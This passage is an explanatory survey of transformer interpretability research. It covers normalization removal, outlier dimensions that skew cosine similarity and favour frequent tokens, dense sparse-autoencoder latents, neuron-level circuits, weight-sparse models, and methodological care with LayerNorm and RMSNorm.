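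Baroni, Khara and colleagues later limited the claim in their paper's title to small transformers (*Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*). GPT-2 dates from 2019, and even its largest version is small by current standards. Newer models could also be harder to convert because their massive activations are more extreme. In the Llama-sized example above, token A's vector was about 42 times as long as an ordinary token's, compared with about seven times in GPT-2 Medium. Dividing by a constant that suits ordinary tokens would leave token A's vector about 42 times the usual size when it enters the next block.

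*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) removes normalization more gradually. A gate moves each layer from normalization to a fixed linear map, and an extra loss term holds the final stream at a set length. Without that term, a model with no final normalization can make its predictions more confident just by lengthening the stream. GPT-2 models with all normalization removed remained competitive in several settings and had modestly higher loss in others.

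A limited search found no examples of normalization being removed from a released RMSNorm model such as Llama or Qwen. RMSNorm itself should not prevent removal, since a LayerNorm model can be converted to RMSNorm without changing the function it computes. It is not yet known whether a larger model with massive activations can adapt to a constant divisor, or how much fine-tuning that would take.

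## Measured interpretability of neurons and of directions in language models

A coordinate can stand out statistically without meaning anything to a person. The outlier dimensions of the residual stream nearly fit this description, since they reveal little about the particular text. They also distort common ways of comparing vectors. Neurons in the MLP's hidden layer, where the activation function fixes the axes, have turned out to be more useful units than many researchers assumed, though they are not always understandable.

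### How a few coordinates distort cosine similarity

Researchers often compare two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. All four of their transformers have 768 coordinates, so each coordinate would supply about 0.13% of the total if all contributed equally. The actual shares were very different:

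| Model | Layer | Average cosine similarity | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In XLNet's final layer, coordinate 667 averages 180, while the others have a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose that coordinate were exactly 180 for every token and the other 767 were random. The vector formed by those 767 would have a length of about 21, so any two tokens would have a cosine similarity of about $180^2/(180^2+21^2)$, or 0.99, regardless of the tokens' meanings.

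A constant offset like this raises every similarity but need not change which pairs are most alike. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the top coordinates and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining ones could explain. With one coordinate removed, the rest explained 4.6% in BERT's layer 11 and 2.8% in XLNet's final layer. In GPT-2's final layer, the rest explained 82% with one removed and 23% with three removed. In these layers, one to three coordinates thus largely determined which tokens counted as similar.

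Those coordinates mostly tracked position and punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the similarity between the first tokens of two inputs averaged above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens in other positions.

Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero and found that the ones that dominated similarity in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had only a tiny effect on the predicted probabilities. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. This is consistent with Kovaleva and colleagues' finding that disabling BERT's outliers damaged the model.

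The most successful remedy was standardization. For each coordinate, one subtracts its mean over a body of text and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Standardizing each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, is BatchNorm's calculation without the gain and shift, applied by the analyst instead of the network. Timkey and van Schijndel tested it on four collections of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Standardized vectors matched the ratings better in nearly every layer, except for early layers of BERT. The last layers had seemed to lose information about word meaning, but after standardization they did about as well as the middle layers or better. Subtracting the mean alone did not fix the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because one to three of their coordinates also vary enormously.

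Standardization works here because the outliers lie along coordinate axes. After a random rotation, each coordinate would contain a small part of every outlier, all the standard deviations would be similar, and dividing by them would leave the outlier directions as dominant as before. An analyst would instead have to remove the directions of greatest variance or whiten the vectors fully.

### Outlier dimensions that favour frequent words

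Some outlier dimensions do have an identifiable function. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the vector that $W_U$ converts into next-token scores. They gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words and ranked the magnitudes of all the values in that vector. A coordinate counted as an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1%. They then set either the outliers or everything else to zero:

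| Model | Normalization | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with outliers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | LayerNorm | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | RMSNorm | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | RMSNorm | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | RMSNorm | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | RMSNorm | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
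| OPT 13B | LayerNorm | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | RMSNorm | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| StableLM 2 12B | LayerNorm | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

With only its 36 outliers left, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. This prediction is crude but somewhat useful, since "the" and "a" together are the right answer 7.5% of the time. Removing the outliers had the opposite effect, raising the number of different tokens that Pythia predicted from 7,504 to 11,116.

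The outliers raise the scores of common words even when a common word would be wrong. When Pythia predicted "States", correctly or not, its outliers still added about 5 to the score for "the", as much as when it predicted "the". It predicted "States" because the other 5,084 coordinates added even more to that word's score. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers act like a constant term, which the rest of the vector has to outweigh whenever a rarer word fits better.

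LayerNorm's learned shift $\beta$ can supply such a constant directly, because it adds $W_U\beta$ to the scores for every input. In Pythia, 20 of the 39 extreme entries in the final shift are at outlier dimensions, as are 16 of the 52 extreme gains. Fewer than one of each would be expected there by chance. RMSNorm has no shift, so a model that uses it would need consistently large coordinates to get the same effect. The overlap in Pythia does not show that the gains and shifts made these coordinates large. In Llama 3 8B, only the last MLP's output weights showed a comparable overlap.

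This account fits five of the eight models. In OPT and Gemma 2, the outliers added almost nothing to the scores of the tokens they favoured. StableLM depended on its outliers, but without them it predicted fewer different tokens rather than more. Both groups include models with LayerNorm and models with RMSNorm, so the type of normalization does not explain the difference.

Pythia also learned to favour frequent words before it had most of these outliers. After 500 training steps, it had only one outlier dimension but predicted just 667 different tokens. Many more outliers appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them noticeably reduced accuracy only after that.

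As a group, the outliers therefore encode something real about language, but their values carry little information about any particular passage. Most are not outliers in earlier layers, and the finding does not explain the dimensions that stay large throughout a model, for which Qiu and colleagues proposed the rescaling hypothesis.

### Sparse autoencoders and dense latents

To find more informative directions in the stream, many researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

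$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The vector $f$ has many more entries than $x$. Training makes most of them zero for any given token while keeping $\hat x$ close to $x$. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$, and researchers interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

An SAE does not need a privileged basis in the stream. If a rotation $Q$ turns every $x$ into $Qx$, replacing $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $W_{\text{enc}}Q^\top$ and rotating $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ by $Q$ leaves the latents and the length of the error $x-\hat x$ unchanged. The learned directions could still line up with coordinates if the model's features do. A limited search found no published measurement of this. The team that compared Adam with SGD in a 12-million-parameter model mentions early evidence of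 alignment with the outlier dimensions, but gives no figures.

Some SAE latents are dense. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. Like outlier dimensions, these latents are active for a wide range of inputs. Some researchers had suspected that SAE training creates them.

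To test this, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing a subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the dense signals exist in the residual stream itself.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can take either sign. If the quantity is 3, one latent is 3 and the other is 0, and if it is −3, their values are swapped.

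Some of the dense latents have recognizable functions. Early in the model, several track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. In the last layers, others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. At layer 25, about 40% of the dense latents have a substantial component along the ten directions that $W_U$ shrinks the most. The confidence neurons described earlier also use these directions. Removing one such latent's direction changed the entropy of the predictions, but the change was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the RMSNorm scale fixed, so these latents affect entropy mostly through normalization.

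The study leaves more than half of the dense latents unexplained. Sun and colleagues also warn that the dense latents may span the right subspace but along the wrong axes. Because these latents are so often active together, an SAE can reconstruct the activations as well from mixtures of the true features as from the features themselves, so reconstruction quality does not determine the basis within that subspace.

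### Neurons as units of a circuit

The argument against using neurons as units of analysis is that superposition can make one neuron respond to several unrelated features. Recent work on circuits, the sets of units that produce a particular behaviour, has therefore mostly used SAE features or similar learned units.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP's output, after a matrix has projected the hidden layer back to the residual stream. The output's values are coordinates in that stream, where no activation function fixes the axes. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden activations just before that matrix.

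Their main test is subject–verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B reads a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars" and has to prefer "have" to "has". They rank units by estimated importance, keep the top $k$, and freeze all others at their average activations. If $m$ is the score of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{all frozen})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{all frozen})} .$$

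A perfect circuit scores 1. They also freeze the circuit and keep everything else, in which case the same ratio should fall to 0.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than similarly scoring circuits made of output coordinates. The neurons and output coordinates are in the same block, separated by a single matrix, so this is strong evidence that the basis matters, as the symmetry arguments predict.

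Neurons did not immediately match SAE features. With a standard method of estimating importance, integrated gradients, they still needed somewhat larger circuits. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to another method, RelP, which replaces the nonlinear operations with linear ones that agree with them on the given input. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores, out of 458,752 in the model. (A neuron counts separately at each token position.)

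The result depends partly on the attribution method and comes from tests on simple grammatical templates. In tests of two Gemma 2 models with integrated gradients, analyses using neurons again needed about 100 times fewer units than those using MLP outputs, and came close to those using SAE features.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Even with the candidates limited to 1,000 neurons, reaching 80% faithfulness required about 100,000 connections. Some neurons in the agreement circuits have sensible interpretations, such as one that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another, according to its automatic description, responds positively to "themes of production processes" and negatively to words such as the French "pourrait" and "va". This neuron may well help the model choose a verb, but its description hardly explains how.

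The evidence from a second task is more encouraging. When the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 of the neurons it used had high attribution scores. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the activations up or down changed the model's top answer. For example, weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. A single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

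However, they chose those 23 neurons by hand and excluded 12 neurons that were active in every dataset and at many positions. Excluding them is sensible for explaining one answer, but the dense latents show that constantly active units can have functions too.

The strongest argument for neurons is that they are part of the model, so they need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* notes that SAE features are also difficult to follow through an MLP, because they usually combine a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Transcoders address this by replacing the whole MLP with a wider one in which few units are active.

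SAEs have the advantage in the residual stream, which has no neurons. They also narrow the search for what causes a model's output to differ between two versions of a prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 425,984 latents in a set of SAEs for its residual stream. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 of those latents change between the two versions, so the rest cannot explain the difference in output. An SAE may also be able to separate features that share a neuron.

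### Training the coordinates to be meaningful

A different approach is to train a model whose coordinates are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in each block.

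Sparse weights privilege the coordinates of the residual stream, because a rotation destroys sparsity. If a neuron reads only the first coordinate, rotating the axes by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two makes it read both. A limit on the number of connections therefore favors storing each concept in few coordinates. This source of alignment between concepts and coordinates does not depend on Adam. Gao and colleagues used AdamW, but with $\epsilon=0.1$, a very large value that probably made its updates less dependent on the axes.

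They chose RMSNorm over LayerNorm so that zero would keep a special meaning in the residual stream. RMSNorm leaves a zero at zero, while LayerNorm's mean subtraction usually shifts it. They also wanted to fold the gains into the weights that follow without adding connections. For the weights (0, 3, 0, 0), folding in the gains changes only the 3, while folding in the mean subtraction would give (−0.75, 2.25, −0.75, −0.75), which has four connections instead of one.

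To compare models, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string, and searched for the smallest circuit that solved each one. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Part of this gap may come from the choice of units. The circuits include individual residual stream coordinates, which are nearly arbitrary in an ordinary model, and the results of Arora and colleagues suggest that using them would put that model at a disadvantage.

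The quotation-mark circuit, with 12 units and 9 connections, is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

In another circuit, stream coordinate 1249 represents how deeply a list is nested. The model computes this depth by averaging over the preceding tokens, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Successful predictions like this are better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone.

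*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from units to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have individual explanations, which is not true of ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the frontier. On harder tasks, many units still take part in several unrelated computations. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on three natural-language tasks, presents four lines of evidence that the search finds circuits the full model does not really use. Since the search favors small circuits that solve the task, it could settle on a shortcut that plays little part in the full model.

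### Privileged directions that are not coordinates

Since 2026, some researchers have also used "privileged" for directions in the stream that have nothing to do with the coordinate axes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it for directions linked to words that a model is ready to say. For each layer $\ell$, they average the effect of a small change in the stream on the final layer, at the same token and all later ones:

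$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t .$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts. Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is then a direction corresponding to one vocabulary token. Gurnee and colleagues report that only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time, and that the model's weights read from and write to them more broadly than they do for other directions. Suppressing this part of the activations leaves a model's writing fluent but impairs its complex reasoning.

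These directions are privileged by their function, even after a rotation. If $Q$ rotates the whole stream, $J_\ell$ becomes $QJ_\ell Q^\top$ and $W_U$ becomes $W_UQ^\top$, so their product becomes $W_UJ_\ell Q^\top$. Every token's direction rotates with the activations, and the method produces the same list of words. A privileged basis in the older sense would disappear under the same rotation. There are also more of these directions than coordinates, so they can't all be perpendicular and don't form a set of axes.

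*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* uses "privileged" in yet another sense. It removes the predicted token's direction in $W_U$ from the activations, then sorts the remaining directions by how much the activations vary along them across a set of prompts. It calls the resulting structure privileged because it recurs in 18 models and affects their behaviour. Randomly rotating the activations within the few most variable directions changed the first generated token in 64% of cases. This structure would also survive a rotation of the whole model, but it depends on the prompts used to measure it.

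Neither finding is evidence for or against a privileged coordinate basis. Anyone who claims that part of the stream is "privileged" needs to specify what that part differs from and whether the difference would remain after a rotation.

### Handling normalization in an analysis

Normalization layers can mislead an analyst in several ways, most of which are easy to avoid.

Folding the normalization gains into the weights that follow, before comparing weights or directions, accounts for how the gains rescale each coordinate. For example, if one block writes (1, 1) to the stream and a later neuron has input weights (1, −1), their dot product is zero, so the two seem unconnected. But if the gains are 2 and 1, the neuron's effective weights are (2, −1), and the dot product is 1. Folding also prevents an outlier coordinate with a gain of 0.006 from looking more influential than it is.

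In a model with LayerNorm, the mean of each vector's coordinates should also be subtracted before measuring cosine similarity. LayerNorm removes this component before each block, but it still affects the similarity of the original vectors. For example, (6, 5, 5, 4) and (4, 5, 5, 6) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but subtracting their means gives (1, 0, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 0, 1), so the next block receives opposite inputs. The correction will often be small, since Gupta and colleagues found that hidden vectors have almost no such component on average. It does not apply to RMSNorm models, where this component can carry information like any other. Timkey and van Schijndel made a different correction, subtracting the average vector of a body of text.

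First tokens need separate treatment because their massive activations can overwhelm any average. For example, if a coordinate varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 across 999 tokens, but the first token has the value 2,500, the standard deviation across all 1,000 tokens is 79. Standardizing would then shrink the variation among the other 999 tokens almost to nothing. The same applies to any other token with massive activations, such as an early "." token in Llama 2 7B. These tokens are still worth analyzing separately because many attention heads rely on them.

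Once those tokens are set aside, standardizing the coordinates before computing cosine similarity or distance can keep a few outlier dimensions from determining which vectors count as similar. The model computes with the unstandardized vectors, so the standardized ones are suitable for comparing tokens but not for estimating how much a coordinate affects the output.

Attribution requires a decision about the normalization scale. A common method multiplies each input by the gradient with respect to it and treats the product as that input's contribution. For RMSNorm without a gain, these contributions always add up to zero. Doubling $x$ leaves the output $n(x)$ unchanged, so moving along $x$ has no effect:

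$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial n(x)}{\partial x_i}=0 .$$

For the vector (3, 4), the first output is 0.85. The method assigns 0.54 to the first coordinate and −0.54 to the second, which sum to zero. Treating the divisor as a constant gives contributions of 0.85 and 0, which sum to the output. This is why Arora and colleagues hold the divisor constant in RelP.

Freezing the normalization scale hides any effect a component has by changing that scale, which is how confidence neurons and the related dense latents work. An analyst can check for this with the test Stolfo and colleagues applied to confidence neurons, which compares the effect of removing the component when the scale is frozen and when it is free to change. If the two effects differ substantially, the frozen-scale attribution is incomplete.
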